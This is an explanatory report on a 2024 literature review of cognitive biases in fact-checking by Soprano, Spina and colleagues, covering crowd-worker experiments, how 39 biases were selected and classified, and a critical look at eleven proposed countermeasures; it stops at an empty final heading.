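# Damiano Spina and colleagues on cognitive biases in fact-checking and their countermeasures

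## Fact-checking, crowd workers and the evidence of bias before the review

*Cognitive Biases in Fact-Checking and Their Countermeasures*, by Soprano, Roitero and colleagues, is a literature review of the errors of thinking that can distort people's judgement of whether a public statement is true. It appeared online in *Information Processing & Management* on 3 February 2024. The review covers 39 biases, selected from a list of 221, and proposes 11 countermeasures. Four of the seven authors, Michael Soprano, Kevin Roitero, David La Barbera and Stefano Mizzaro, were at the University of Udine in Italy. The others were Davide Ceolin of Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica in Amsterdam, Damiano Spina of RMIT University in Melbourne and Gianluca Demartini of the University of Queensland. The contribution statement credits Spina with conceptualization and with reviewing and editing the text, and Soprano,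 Roitero and La Barbera with writing the original draft.

Spina works in text analytics and information retrieval, the study of how people find information with search systems. According to RMIT University's staff page *Damiano Spina*, Spina's research centres on how users interact with these systems, including voice assistants, and how to evaluate them, including for fairness.

### How fact-checkers reach a verdict

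Fact-checking means finding out whether a public statement is true and publishing the verdict with its evidence. Soprano and colleagues divide the work into five steps, whose order can vary. Someone decides whether a statement matters to enough people to be worth checking. The checkers look for evidence, judge how true the statement is, discuss the judgement until they agree, and publish a final verdict. The review deals mainly with the judging step. In this report, an assessor is anyone who does that judging, whether a journalist or an untrained member of the public.

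Soprano and colleagues describe how three well-known organisations check facts. At PolitiFact, which checks American politicians, the reporter proposes a rating on a six-level scale: Pants on Fire, False, Mostly False, Half True, Mostly True and True. The reporter and an editor work on the rating until they agree. Two more editors then review it, considering whether the statement is literally true, whether it can be read another way, whether the speaker offered proof, and how PolitiFact has ruled on similar statements. The editors then decide the rating by majority vote. PolitiFact still gives these ratings, and Sanders (2026) announced partnerships with local newsrooms to produce them for the 2026 midterm elections.

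FactCheck.org, a project of the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, does not use a rating scale. According to its *Our Process* (2025), staff ask the speaker for evidence and drop the statement if the evidence supports it. Otherwise they do their own research and write an article. In most cases, four people who did not help write the article review it: a line editor, a copy editor, a fact-checker and the director of the Annenberg center. Because staff drop accurate statements before publication, the articles are not a representative sample of what politicians say.

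RMIT ABC Fact Check was a joint unit of RMIT University and the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC), the country's public broadcaster. Its director approved each statement for checking. A researcher consulted experts in the field, and sometimes the speaker, and wrote a draft. An experienced fact-checker then questioned the researcher about gaps until satisfied, and the whole team discussed the verdict. The published wording varied a good deal, but for its records the team reduced each verdict to False, In Between or True. (The review's acknowledgements name Spina as a research collaborator of RMIT FactLab, at the same university.)

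The Australian unit no longer exists. Less than three weeks after the review appeared, Crikey (2024) published a statement from RMIT that the partnership would end on 30 June 2024. The Conversation reported that the ABC replaced the unit with an in-house team, ABC News Verify. In *Fact Check ends. How can we test political claims?*, ABC Friends took the old team's farewell message as a hint that the new team might not check politicians. ABC News Verify is still operating. One of its journalists was a finalist for a 2025 Walkley award, and it works with a group of researchers that includes Spina, according to ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making.

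All three organisations relied on human judgement alone, so Soprano and colleagues infer that they were open to cognitive bias. The researchers did not measure bias in the organisations' verdicts.

### Why researchers turned to crowd workers

Each of these routines requires several trained people to check a single statement, and the supply of such people has stopped growing. The number of active fact-checking units worldwide fell from 424 in 2022 to 417 in 2023, the first drop since the Duke Reporters' Lab began counting in 2014. The lab's *2026 census* (2026) found further losses amid funding pressure, although most projects have survived.

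Well before that decline, researchers had begun asking crowd workers, non-experts paid small sums for small online tasks, to judge statements. A requester can send the same statement to ten workers and average their answers within hours. Several of the review's authors had been running such studies since 2018. They found that crowd judgements correlate with those of experts, and that a worker's background, including political orientation, strongly affects the quality of the answers.

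A cognitive bias is a systematic error of judgement that comes from the limits of human thinking. Unlike a conflict of interest, it doesn't require a stake in the answer. Soprano and colleagues borrow an explanation from evolutionary psychology. People can rarely work out the exact odds of a mistake, so natural selection may have favoured rough habits of judgement that avoid the most harmful mistakes while tolerating less harmful ones. Systematic error matters for crowdsourcing because averaging removes most of the error when workers err at random, some too high and some too low, but not when they all err in the same direction.

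Crowd judgements are also used to train software that checks statements automatically. A developer gives a machine-learning program thousands of statements labelled for truthfulness, and the program adjusts itself until its output matches the labels, which are its only standard of truth. If the workers rated popular politicians' statements too high, the program will learn to do the same, perhaps from the politicians' names or the phrases they favour. Testing it on more labels from the same workers would not expose the fault, because those labels would share the bias. Soprano and colleagues illustrate the danger with an image-recognition program that labelled Black people as gorillas. That case comes from another field, and they don't estimate how much bias passes from truthfulness labels into automatic checkers.

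### The experiment of Draws and colleagues

*The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks* (2022), by Draws, La Barbera and colleagues, provided direct evidence on crowd workers two years before the review. Five of the review's seven authors co-wrote it, but Spina did not. The team formed seven hypotheses from patterns they found in data that the review's seven authors had collected for *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (2021). They then registered the hypotheses, the design and the analysis plan before collecting new data, so that they could not choose their tests afterwards to suit the results.

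The 180 political statements came from PolitiFact (120) and RMIT ABC Fact Check (60), with ten for each combination of party and truth level. The parties were the Republicans and Democrats in the United States and the Liberal and Labor parties in Australia. The workers were all based in the United States and were paid two dollars each through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker answered questionnaires on their political views, trust in politics and belief in science, took a short reasoning test, and judged eleven statements, two of which the researchers had written as quality checks. They also reported how much they liked each speaker and how confident they were in each judgement.

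Of the 2,742 people who took part, 302 finished. Three quarters gave up, nearly all of them on reaching the first statement, and 14% failed a quality check, so the results describe an unusually persistent minority. (The paper also gives a total of 2,200 judgements, which would fit 200 workers at eleven statements each. The reported test statistic for the average error fits a sample of about 300.)

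Experts and workers had used different scales, so Draws and colleagues converted all the ratings to a three-point scale. PolitiFact's two lowest ratings became −1, its two middle ratings 0 and its two highest 1. The Australian unit's three levels converted directly. The workers had used a five-point scale from −2 to 2, and their negative answers became −1 and their positive answers 1.

The judgement error is the worker's score minus the expert's score on the same scale, so a positive error means the worker rated the statement as truer than the expert did. Suppose experts scored four statements −1, −1, 0 and 1, and a worker scored them 1, −1, 0 and 0. The errors are 2, 0, 0 and −1. The mean error is 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25, so this worker overestimates truthfulness on average. Dropping the minus sign before averaging gives the mean absolute error, 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75, which measures how far off the worker was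 in either direction. Both measures are necessary because a worker who makes large mistakes in both directions can have a mean error of zero.

Because the team ran seven tests, it counted a result as significant only if its p-value was below 0.05 ÷ 7, or about 0.007. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect.

| Hypothesis | Outcome | Statistic |
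|---|---|---|
| Workers overestimate truthfulness in general | Supported | Mean error 0.33, p < 0.001 |
| Workers overestimate more when they like the speaker | Supported | Correlation 0.25, p < 0.001 |
| More confident workers make larger errors | Supported | Coefficient 0.06, p < 0.001 |
| Workers with stronger belief in science make smaller errors | Opposite found | Coefficient 0.07, p = 0.003 |
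| Workers with more trust in politics make larger errors | No evidence | Coefficient −0.04, p = 0.020 |
| Better reasoners make smaller errors | No evidence | Coefficient 0.02, p = 0.152 |
| Errors depend on the match between the worker's party and the statement's | No evidence | F = 1.59, p = 0.112 |

The average worker placed statements a third of a step too high on the three-score scale. This may be partly because the workers answered on a scale from disagreement to agreement, and people who fill in surveys tend to agree with the statements they are shown. The mapping of the scales does not explain the overestimation. It puts Mostly False at 0 when −1 would also have been defensible, which raises the expert scores and makes the overestimation look smaller.

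The same habit could explain some of the link with liking, since a worker who favours the high end of every scale will report both more liking and more truth. Believing a statement could also make workers like the person who made it. Draws and colleagues attribute the link to the affect heuristic, the tendency to rely on feelings in place of evidence. That is plausible, but a correlation of 0.25 is modest, and settling the point would take an experiment that varied the speaker's name. They interpret the result for confidence as overconfidence. This effect is also small, although it also appears when confidence is the only trait in the analysis.

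Contrary to the prediction, workers with a stronger belief in science made slightly larger errors. Soprano's doctoral thesis, *In Crowd Veritas* (2023), also reports the experiment but is inconsistent about this result. One line in a summary list describes these workers as more accurate, while the table of tests and the surrounding discussion describe them as less accurate. The table matches the original paper, so the line is evidently a mistake. The finding is fragile in any case, because belief in science on its own hardly correlated with the size of the errors, and the link appeared only in a model that included other traits.

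The party test was the team's check for confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. It found no such bias, but it was a crude test. A third of the statements came from Australian parties that few American workers would know, and a worker's party is only a rough guide to whether that worker agrees with a particular statement. The mean error nevertheless differed between the Australian parties, at 0.51 for Labor and 0.08 for the Liberals. Draws and colleagues suggest that party labels may matter even to people who do not know the parties. But with only thirty statements per party, the content of those statements seems at least as good an explanation.

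### When a bias improves a judgement

In the earlier dataset, workers, especially Republicans, had a slight tendency to overestimate the truthfulness of statements most when they came from their own side. As a result, the average worker judged the other side's statements more accurately. For example, if a general tendency to overestimate adds 0.3 to a worker's scores, and party feeling adds 0.2 for allies and subtracts 0.2 for opponents, the mean error is 0.5 for the worker's own side and 0.1 for the other side, where the two biases largely cancel.

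This improvement holds only on average. Hostility that lowers a worker's score for a false statement from 0 to −1 corrects an error, but the same hostility towards a true statement lowers a correct 1 to 0 and creates one. Hostility corrects more errors than it creates because workers so often overestimate truthfulness.

The preregistered test did not confirm the party pattern, but the link with liking held up. It could work the same way, since workers' scores were too high to begin with and workers gave lower scores to speakers they disliked. This complicates Draws and colleagues' advice to hide the speaker's identity where possible. Hiding the name should lower the inflated scores of popular speakers, but it would also remove the dislike that had been lowering other scores, so a requester who tries this needs to check that the errors have shrunk overall.

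## How the review selected and grouped 39 biases

Draws and colleagues had tested a few biases they had noticed in earlier data. Soprano and colleagues wanted a complete list, so they gathered every cognitive bias they could find in general catalogues, regardless of field, and then asked whether each one could affect an assessor.

### From four catalogues to 221 biases

Wikipedia had the longest catalogue, with 227 biases. The Decision Lab, an applied research firm, listed 103, and a 2012 paper by Martin Hilbert listed nine. Dimara, Franconeri and colleagues collected 154 in *A Task-based Taxonomy of Cognitive Biases for Information Visualization* (2018) to show designers of charts and other data displays how people's reasoning can go wrong.

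The four catalogues overlap heavily. After removing duplicates and sorting out ambiguous names, Soprano and colleagues had a list of 221 biases, fewer than they had taken from Wikipedia alone. They listed biases separately even when the differences were subtle, because psychologists have no agreed way of classifying them.

The catalogues are also less independent than they look. Dimara and colleagues started from the same Wikipedia page in November 2017, when it listed 176 biases. They kept 151 and added three. Much of the merged list therefore comes from a single page that, as they point out, researchers do not curate. The page had gained 51 entries by the time Soprano and colleagues used it. Soprano and colleagues give no retrieval date, so readers cannot tell exactly which version they used.

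They then searched for each bias by name in six databases, including Google Scholar, Scopus and PubMed. They wanted one definition of each bias and, if possible, one reference linking it to fact-checking.

### What PRISMA contributed

The authors took the outline of their procedure from PRISMA, the Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses. A systematic review gathers the studies on a question by a fixed procedure, and a meta-analysis pools their numerical results. PRISMA consists of a 27-item checklist of what such reviews should report and a flow diagram for recording how many studies the reviewers found, rejected and kept. The article calls PRISMA a methodology for conducting reviews. Soprano changed this to the more accurate "guidelines" in the definitive version of the thesis. A review that follows the checklist is easier to inspect, but the reviewers' choices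 may still be wrong.

PRISMA suits questions such as whether a drug works, where a reviewer needs every trial because missing the unfavourable ones would make the drug look better than it is. A reviewer listing biases needs to avoid missing any bias, but does not need every study of each one. One sound description of the anchoring effect is enough to put it on the list, and further studies of it would not change the list.

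For this reason Soprano and colleagues set aside all or part of seven items:

- the size of effects (item 12)
- differences between studies and the robustness of the combined results (13)
- flaws in the individual studies (18)
- statistical analyses (20)
- distortion from missing results (21)
- confidence in the overall evidence (22)
- registration of the review (24)

Most of these items make little sense without numbers to pool. But items 18 and 22 would have required the authors to assess how good the evidence for each bias was, which matters for a list of biases too. Registration would also have been useful, because a public plan lets readers check whether the selection rules changed during the review.

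The authors kept the PRISMA item that asks reviewers to name the borderline cases they rejected and explain why. For this item, the checklist in Soprano's thesis refers readers to a section that gives general grounds for exclusion but does not name any rejected biases.

### From 221 biases to 39

Soprano and colleagues asked whether a peer-reviewed work describes each bias, whether the bias is clearly defined, with its causes and areas of application explained, and whether one can imagine a fact-checking situation in which it would occur, ideally with support from the literature.

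Two authors independently went through all 221 biases, reading definitions and practical examples, and each justified their choices with examples from fact-checking. They then compared lists and resolved all their disagreements through discussion. A third author checked the agreed list for completeness and consistency. This procedure guards against one person's oversight, but the authors do not report how often the first two disagreed, so readers cannot judge how much the result depended on who selected the biases.

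When in doubt, the two selectors kept a bias, even if it seemed unlikely to occur. In information retrieval terms, they favoured recall (finding everything relevant) over precision (finding only what is relevant). This is sensible for a first list, because later researchers can test and remove a doubtful entry but may never think of a missing one.

### Seven tasks and five flavors

To make the 39 biases easier to handle, Soprano and colleagues sorted them using the scheme of Dimara and colleagues. For nearly every bias, Dimara's team had found a paper that tested it on people, and had noted what the participants were doing when the bias appeared. One researcher labelled these tasks and two others revised the labels. The team then grouped similar tasks and named the groups. The table gives the seven groups and the number of biases Soprano and colleagues put in each.

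| Task | What people do | Biases |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation | Assess the value of a quantity | 12 |
| Hypothesis assessment | Investigate whether a hypothesis is true or false | 6 |
| Recall | Recall or recognise earlier material | 6 |
| Opinion reporting | Answer questions about their political, moral or social beliefs | 5 |
| Causal attribution | Assess what caused something | 4 |
| Decision | Choose one of several options | 3 |
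| Other | Anything else | 2 |

Within each task, Dimara and colleagues grouped the biases by "flavor", or how they distort thinking. In the association flavor, links between pieces of information sway people's judgement. The baseline flavor involves comparison with a reference point, and the inertia flavor involves the prospect of changing the current state. In the outcome flavor, people are swayed by how well something fits a result they expect or want. In the self-perspective flavor, the distortion comes from a person's own point of view. The team developed the flavors intuitively and did not consider them a main contribution.

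The next table shows where Soprano and colleagues placed each bias. An asterisk marks the four that were new to the scheme.

| Bias | Meaning | Task | Flavor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring effect | Relying too heavily on one piece of information, usually the first | Estimation | Baseline |
| Availability heuristic | Overestimating the likelihood of events fresh in memory | Estimation | Association |
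| Base rate fallacy | Focusing on specific details and ignoring general information | Estimation | Baseline |
| Compassion fade | Acting more compassionately towards a small group of victims | Estimation | Baseline |
| Conjunction fallacy | Thinking two things together likelier than one of them alone | Estimation | Association |
| Conservatism bias | Revising a belief too little in the light of new evidence | Estimation | Inertia |
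| Dunning-Kruger effect | Overrating one's competence through lack of knowledge | Estimation | Baseline |
| Illusion of validity | Overrating a judgement because the information is consistent | Estimation | Outcome |
| Optimism bias | Underestimating the chance of bad outcomes | Estimation | Self-perspective |
| Outcome bias | Judging a decision by its result, not its quality at the time | Estimation | Outcome |
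| Overconfidence effect | Being too sure of one's own answers | Estimation | Baseline |
| Salience bias* | Attending to striking items and ignoring unremarkable ones | Estimation | Self-perspective |
| Availability cascade | Finding a belief plausible because it is widely available | Hypothesis assessment | Association |
| Barnum effect | Filling gaps in vague information from personal experience | Hypothesis assessment | Outcome |
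| Belief bias | Judging an argument's logic by its conclusion | Hypothesis assessment | Outcome |
| Confirmation bias | Favouring information that fits existing beliefs | Hypothesis assessment | Outcome |
| Illusory correlation | Seeing a link between unrelated events | Hypothesis assessment | Outcome |
| Illusory truth effect | Believing what is easy to process or often repeated | Hypothesis assessment | Association |
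| Choice-supportive bias | Remembering one's choices as better than they were | Recall | Outcome |
| Consistency bias* | Seeing past events as resembling present behaviour | Recall | Inertia |
| Declinism | Seeing the past favourably and the future unfavourably | Recall | Outcome |
| Google effect | Forgetting what a search engine can easily find again | Recall | Association |
| Hindsight bias | Seeing past events as having been predictable | Recall | Outcome |
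| Telescoping effect | Placing recent events too far back and remote ones too near | Recall | Association |
| Backfire effect | Believing something more strongly after seeing contrary evidence | Opinion reporting | Inertia |
| Bandwagon effect | Believing something because many others do | Opinion reporting | Outcome |
| Courtesy bias* | Giving a socially accepted answer to avoid offence | Opinion reporting | Self-perspective |
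| Proportionality bias* | Assuming that big events have big causes | Opinion reporting | Baseline |
| Stereotypical bias | Discriminating on a personal trait such as gender | Opinion reporting | Outcome |
| Fundamental attribution error | Explaining behaviour by character and neglecting circumstances | Causal attribution | Self-perspective |
| Hostile attribution bias | Reading hostility into behaviour that is not hostile | Causal attribution | Outcome |
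| Ingroup bias | Favouring members of one's own group | Causal attribution | Self-perspective |
| Just-world hypothesis | Believing that the world is just | Causal attribution | Outcome |
| Authority bias | Trusting an opinion more because an authority holds it | Decision | Association |
| Automation bias | Following an automated system over one's own correct judgement | Decision | Association |
| Framing effect | Drawing different conclusions from equivalent information | Decision | Association |
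| Attentional bias | Misperceiving because of recurring thoughts | Other | Association |
| Ostrich effect | Avoiding useful but unpleasant information | Other | Outcome |
| Affect heuristic | Relying on emotion in place of concrete information | Missing | Missing |

### Six biases at work

In the classic demonstration of anchoring, described by Dimara and colleagues, people spun a wheel of fortune and then estimated how many African countries belonged to the United Nations. Their answers tended towards the number on the wheel. Assessors meet more plausible anchors. Suppose a politician says that a factory closure eliminated 5,000 jobs. An assessor first finds a search result that gives 4,000, then finds the official record, which gives 1,500. An anchored assessor may settle on a number between 1,500 and 4,000 and rate the statement half true.

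Soprano and colleagues illustrate the framing effect with a hypothetical disaster that kills 400 of 1,000 people. "60% of people survived" and "40% of people did not survive" describe the same outcome, but an assessor may react to them differently. Authority bias can occur when assessors compare statements by two politicians and trust one more because its speaker belongs to the governing party.

Confirmation bias affects the search for evidence as well as the final rating. An assessor who is convinced that crime is rising may check a true statement that it has fallen by looking for reports of a rise and stopping at the first one. The illusory truth effect doesn't require a prior conviction. A campaign slogan can come to seem true because the assessor has heard it so often.

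Hindsight bias depends on when the check takes place. Suppose a minister says that nobody could have foreseen a flood. An assessor checking the statement a year later knows the flood happened, so the old warnings look clearer than they did at the time, and the assessor may be too quick to call the statement false.

### How well the scheme fits fact-checking

Dimara and colleagues grouped biases by task because psychologists disagree about why biases occur. Soprano and colleagues mistakenly write that this scheme groups them by psychological explanation.

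The tasks used to group the biases also come from laboratory experiments. The review lists conservatism bias under estimation because experimenters asked people to revise probabilities, but an assessor would show it by keeping a verdict after finding a document that should change it. Hypothesis assessment describes nearly everything an assessor does, yet that group contains only six biases. The table shows what kind of experiment revealed each bias, but it is less useful to an editor who wants to know which step of a fact-check is most prone to bias.

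Soprano and colleagues report that their placements match the original scheme for all 35 biases the two lists share. This suggests that they adopted the earlier placements, so the agreement does not show that the scheme works for fact-checking. They had to place the other four themselves, and two of those placements are doubtful. Proportionality bias is an assumption about causes, but they put it under opinion reporting instead of causal attribution. They assigned salience bias to the self-perspective flavor, although a striking fact can attract attention without involving the assessor personally. Their reference for salience bias is a paper on ingroup bias, which may have influenced the choice. They acknowledge that the classification is more subjective than the selection, since it rests on agreement between the people sorting the biases.

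### Missing biases and thin references

The affect heuristic is first on the list of 39 biases but is missing from the review's table of tasks and flavors, which therefore has only 38. Soprano's thesis repeats the omission. The omission is probably a mistake, because the 35 shared biases and the four new ones add up to 39. But it means the table lacks the bias that Draws and colleagues had used to explain why workers gave higher truth scores to speakers they liked.

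The printed list of 221 also has smaller errors. The spacing effect, the benefit of studying material at intervals, appears twice. So does implicit bias, once under its own name and once as another name for unconscious bias. One entry equates the framing effect with the frequency illusion, which is the impression that something has become common just after one first notices it. These errors barely change the total, but they show that nobody checked the merged list closely, and the 2025 version of the thesis reprints them.

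Some omissions from the 39 matter more. Truth bias, the tendency to assume that statements are true, is on the long list but not among the 39, even though the crowd workers' clearest error was rating statements as truer than they were. The authors also left out the continued influence effect, in which people keep relying on misinformation after it has been corrected. They may have thought of this as a problem for readers, but an assessor can also see a story before it is retracted. The bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias in others but not in oneself, is missing too, though it could easily lead a professional fact-checker to dismiss the whole list.

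Soprano and colleagues do not explain these three exclusions. They do say that they may have overlooked some biases, that other researchers might choose differently, and that the list is provisional. Those are fair replies to most complaints about a first attempt, but the exclusions are harder to understand because their policy was to keep even unlikely biases.

The authors found literature to support 23 of their 39 fact-checking scenarios and none for the other 16, but this split is a poor guide to which biases have evidence behind them. Several of the 23 references are about something else. The one for the availability heuristic concerns ethical decisions in organisations, and the one for hostile attribution bias concerns violent media. The 16 without references include confirmation bias, even though the review's background section cites a study of confirmation bias and misinformation about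 climate change. They also include the affect heuristic, for which the authors could have cited Draws and colleagues.

Some definitions also fail to meet the authors' first requirement. They cite a *Guardian* article for declinism and the trade magazine *Advertising Age* for authority bias. Peer-reviewed descriptions may well exist, but the review does not cite them.

### The doubtful case of the backfire effect

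The backfire effect became well known through a 2010 study by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. Conservatives who read a correction stating that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction just before the 2003 invasion became more likely to believe that it did have them, and had hidden or destroyed them before American troops arrived. Soprano and colleagues write that the effect can in principle always occur in fact-checking, but the 2019 paper they cite for this, *The Elusive Backfire Effect* by Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter, found no correction that triggered it. Its five experiments tested more than 10,100 people on 52 politically divisive issues, chosen because backfire seemed most likely on them. On the whole, people moved towards the facts even when the facts were awkward for their side.

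The reference supporting the fact-checking scenario is *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, a 2020 research review. In it, Briony Swire-Thompson, Joseph DeGutis and David Lazer concluded that the effect is not a robust finding and called for more reliable measures and stronger experimental designs. The studies they reviewed mostly concern people reading corrections, not assessors gathering evidence, so they do not rule out the effect in assessors, but they give no reason to expect it.

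The review included the backfire effect because its three selection questions ask whether a bias has a description, a definition and a conceivable role in fact-checking, but not whether experiments have confirmed it. Dimara and colleagues looked for an experiment on each bias but did not examine how reliable the experiments were. Soprano and colleagues say that they excluded biases that were not well established and that others should update the list as new evidence appears, but the evidence on the backfire effect was already in their own references.

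## The countermeasures and the stages at which they apply

After listing the biases, Soprano and colleagues looked for published ways to reduce particular ones and kept those that could work in fact-checking. This gave them 11 countermeasures, which are changes to the checking task that should make biases less likely or less harmful. They arranged these by stage into a "bias-aware" pipeline. Two concern the tools that assessors use. The requester controls the search engine and tells assessors about any AI system that supports them. The table shows the other nine, one of which appears twice because the requester recruits several assessors at the start and combines their scores at the end.

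| Stage | Countermeasure | Biases named in the review's summary table | Main support cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Random assignment | Bias in general | Work on assigning tasks to crowd workers |
| General | Several diverse assessors | Bias in general | A study of who crowd workers are |
| General | Enough time | Anchoring, bandwagon | A review of anchoring research, a web article |
| Before | Engagement | Anchoring, framing, illusory correlation, ostrich effect | A study of framing, a review of anchoring research |
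| Before | Instructions | Dunning-Kruger, overconfidence | Studies of crowd tasks and of warnings |
| Before | Training | Bias in general | Studies of people who rate other people's performance |
| During | Discussion | Bias in general | Studies of group decisions and of portfolio marking |
| During | Required evidence | Anchoring, base rate fallacy, framing, illusion of validity, illusory correlation, backfire effect, conservatism | Psychology experiments |
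| During | Revision | Anchoring, attentional bias, availability heuristic, bandwagon, base rate fallacy, framing, salience | Psychology experiments, studies of feedback |
| After | Combining scores | Bias in general | As for several assessors |

Spina and colleagues did not test any of the countermeasures, and hardly any of the studies they cite involve fact-checking. How much a requester can rely on their pipeline therefore depends on whether each study fits the purpose for which they cite it.

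### Measures for the whole task

Random assignment means that chance decides who judges which statements, and in what order. Any two assessors should also share as few statements as possible. If every assessor judges a wild falsehood first and a mild exaggeration second, the exaggeration may look nearly true by comparison, and they will all make the same mistake. If the order varies, only some of them will. Randomising doesn't stop anyone from anchoring, but it keeps one anchor from pushing every score for a statement in the same direction. Soprano and colleagues say in their text that randomising helps against the anchoring and bandwagon effects, though their summary table mentions only bias in general.

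Using several assessors for each statement helps only with errors that differ between them, so Spina and colleagues want a group with varied backgrounds and experience. If some assessors favour one party and some the other, averaging their judgements cancels out part of the favouritism.

Spina and colleagues advise giving assessors an "adequate" amount of time but do not say how much that is. More time might let an assessor get past a first impression. But they also cite a literature review by Furnham and Boo for the finding that overthinking can strengthen anchoring, perhaps because a longer search turns up more reasons that fit the anchor. Their summary table still lists anchoring as a target of this measure, without mentioning that risk. Their evidence that more time reduces the bandwagon effect is an article on a popular psychology website.

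### Before the task

Soprano and colleagues advise putting assessors in a good mood and keeping them engaged, presumably because engaged people read more carefully. For the framing effect, they cite Cheng and Wu's *Debiasing the Framing Effect* (2010), which is about warnings and involvement. Involvement means how much a decision matters to the person making it, which doesn't require a good mood.

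Involvement doesn't always help either. *The reversing influence of involvement on the framing effect* reports two studies in which high involvement made the framing effect larger for emotional choices, such as those about human lives, and smaller for rational ones. The review's own example of framing, the death toll of a disaster, is emotional. Judging whether a statement is true differs from choosing between options, so neither result applies directly, but a requester can't assume that more engagement will reduce the framing effect.

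Engagement is also a doubtful remedy for anchoring. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, describe an earlier experiment that offered a prize for the best estimate. The prize gave people a reason to try harder, but they still anchored.

Clear instructions should tell assessors what to do and encourage them to be sceptical. Spina and colleagues suggest that instructions can also warn assessors about misinformation, and cite Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010), *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation*. In that paper's first experiment, students read about a minibus accident whose victims were at first said to be elderly. A later message retracted this detail for most of the students. Some had read a general warning that reported facts are not always checked before release. Others had read a specific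 warning that explained, with examples, how people keep relying on information after it is retracted. The specific warning reduced that reliance but did not eliminate it, and the general warning did no better than the retraction alone.

Ordinary task instructions resemble the general warning, so to get the benefit, a requester would have to describe the particular error and show what it looks like. The summary table matches instructions with two biases, the Dunning-Kruger and overconfidence effects, but the paper's discussion of instructions cites no study for either.

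Training is the last measure at this stage. Spina and colleagues cite five studies as evidence that it makes assessors more accurate and less biased, and they recommend it in any context. But "assessor" in this literature usually means someone who rates job candidates or medical students. These raters can practise on performances that experienced colleagues have already scored, and fact-checkers could practise the same way on old statements. A lecture on biases would probably achieve less, at least for anchoring. Mussweiler and colleagues describe an experiment in which people anchored just as strongly after being told that the anchor would distort their judgments and in which direction.

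### During the task

Discussion should expose assessors to evidence and objections they would not have looked for alone. Soprano and colleagues recommend that assessors talk in real time where possible. They cite, among other studies, a meta-analysis of decision-making groups and a study of doctors' portfolios in which discussion between markers was meant to make the marks more consistent. Consistency is a weaker goal than accuracy, since a group can agree on the wrong answer.

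Discussion also conflicts with the use of several independent assessors. If the first speaker is confident and wrong, the others may follow, and averaging ten scores will then remove much less error than it would have before. The full list of 221 biases includes groupthink and conformity, but Spina and colleagues selected neither. A requester can keep most of the benefit of both discussion and independent scoring by recording each person's score before the discussion starts.

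Spina and colleagues make their largest claims for required evidence, which means asking assessors to support their judgement with facts or sources. They say this has been shown to reduce five biases. For anchoring, they cite an experiment by Mussweiler and colleagues with 60 car mechanics and dealers, all with more than five years in the job. A man brought in a ten-year-old Opel, asked what it was worth, and mentioned that he had thought of either 2,800 or 5,000 German marks. Half of the experts had to give reasons why his figure was wrong before naming their own, which reduced the influence of his figure.

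Mussweiler and colleagues attribute the result to which facts people recall. Someone who considers whether a car is worth 5,000 marks first thinks of facts that fit that price, and then recalls those facts most easily when estimating its value. Arguing against the price brings other facts to mind. Mussweiler and colleagues also describe an experiment by Chapman and Johnson in which people gave reasons before estimating a Republican's chance of winning the next presidential election. Giving reasons against the anchor removed its effect, but people who gave reasons consistent with it still anchored.

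The review's measure requires assessors to support their verdict with evidence. An assessor who has anchored on "half true" will then look for evidence that the claim is half true. Based on this research, assessors should instead be asked for the best evidence against their verdict, or against whatever they read first.

Soprano and colleagues warn that asking for evidence can also cause biases. They name the backfire effect and conservatism bias, the tendency to revise a belief too little. They give little support for this warning, citing Wood and Porter's paper, which did not find the backfire effect, and a book on how securities prices respond to new information. Their own descriptions of the biases suggest a more likely danger. They write that a request for supporting evidence can bring out confirmation bias, and they link the base rate fallacy to requiring assessors to report their sources,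 even though that fallacy is one of the five biases the request is supposed to reduce. They even count it as an advantage that a short list of facts discourages criticism from other assessors, though an organisation trying to catch its own errors needs that criticism.

Revision means asking assessors to double-check their answers, or offering them alternative labels. It should give them a chance to notice that an early impression, a vivid detail or other people's opinion has influenced the score. The review links revision to five biases, and feedback during the task to anchoring, attentional bias and salience bias. The research cited for feedback includes a study of calorie posting in chain restaurants, one of attention training for people with symptoms of depression, and a more relevant one of crowd workers who could see questions with known answers. Revision also has a limitation, since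 according to the review, choice-supportive bias may keep people from changing their first score.

### Biases without a remedy

The summary table names only 15 of the 39 biases. It includes the backfire effect and conservatism bias because a request for evidence may provoke them. But it lists them in the same column as the biases that the request should reduce, and the authors describe that column as the biases each measure reduces. Anyone who reads only the table will think that the request for evidence reduces these two as well. The definitive version of Soprano's thesis keeps the same pairings.

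Thirteen biases have a countermeasure of their own, including automation bias, which the measures on tools address. For the other 24, including confirmation bias, the illusory truth effect and the affect heuristic, the table lists only the measures against "bias in general". Some of these may well help, particularly a diverse group, but the table doesn't show an editor who is worried about confirmation bias where to begin.

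The review cites works that describe three more specific remedies, none of which is among its 11 countermeasures. Draws and colleagues had suggested hiding the speaker's identity to counter the affect heuristic. Mussweiler and colleagues summarise experiments in which considering the opposite reduced overconfidence, hindsight bias and the biased reading of new information, a form of confirmation bias. The review's background section mentions "adversarial fact-checking", a proposal by Ceci and Williams to pair checkers from different social and political backgrounds.

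### The pipeline applied to PolitiFact

Soprano and colleagues use PolitiFact to show how the pipeline could improve an existing fact-checking process. They say the consensus between reporter and editors is vulnerable to anchoring and bandwagon effects. They suggest randomly assigning statements to assessors and having the assessors discuss them in real time.

The diagnosis is reasonable, because the reporter proposes a rating before the editors give theirs, so everyone starts from the same anchor. Experience is unlikely to protect them. In one study that Mussweiler and colleagues describe, estate agents inspected a house and received the usual information about it, yet the listing price still shifted their valuations by more than $7,000, almost a tenth of the house's value.

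The suggested remedies fit PolitiFact's process less well. Random pairing would change which reporter proposes the rating, but the editors would still see that rating first. It might also assign a statement about tax to a reporter who covers health. Discussion is already part of how PolitiFact's staff decide ratings. A more direct change would be for the editors to read the evidence and write down their own rating before they see the reporter's. They could also list the best reasons against the proposed rating. PolitiFact's editors already do something close to this when they ask whether the statement can be read another way.

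The authors said they planned to discuss practical tests with PolitiFact and the other two organisations.

### How to test revision against anchoring

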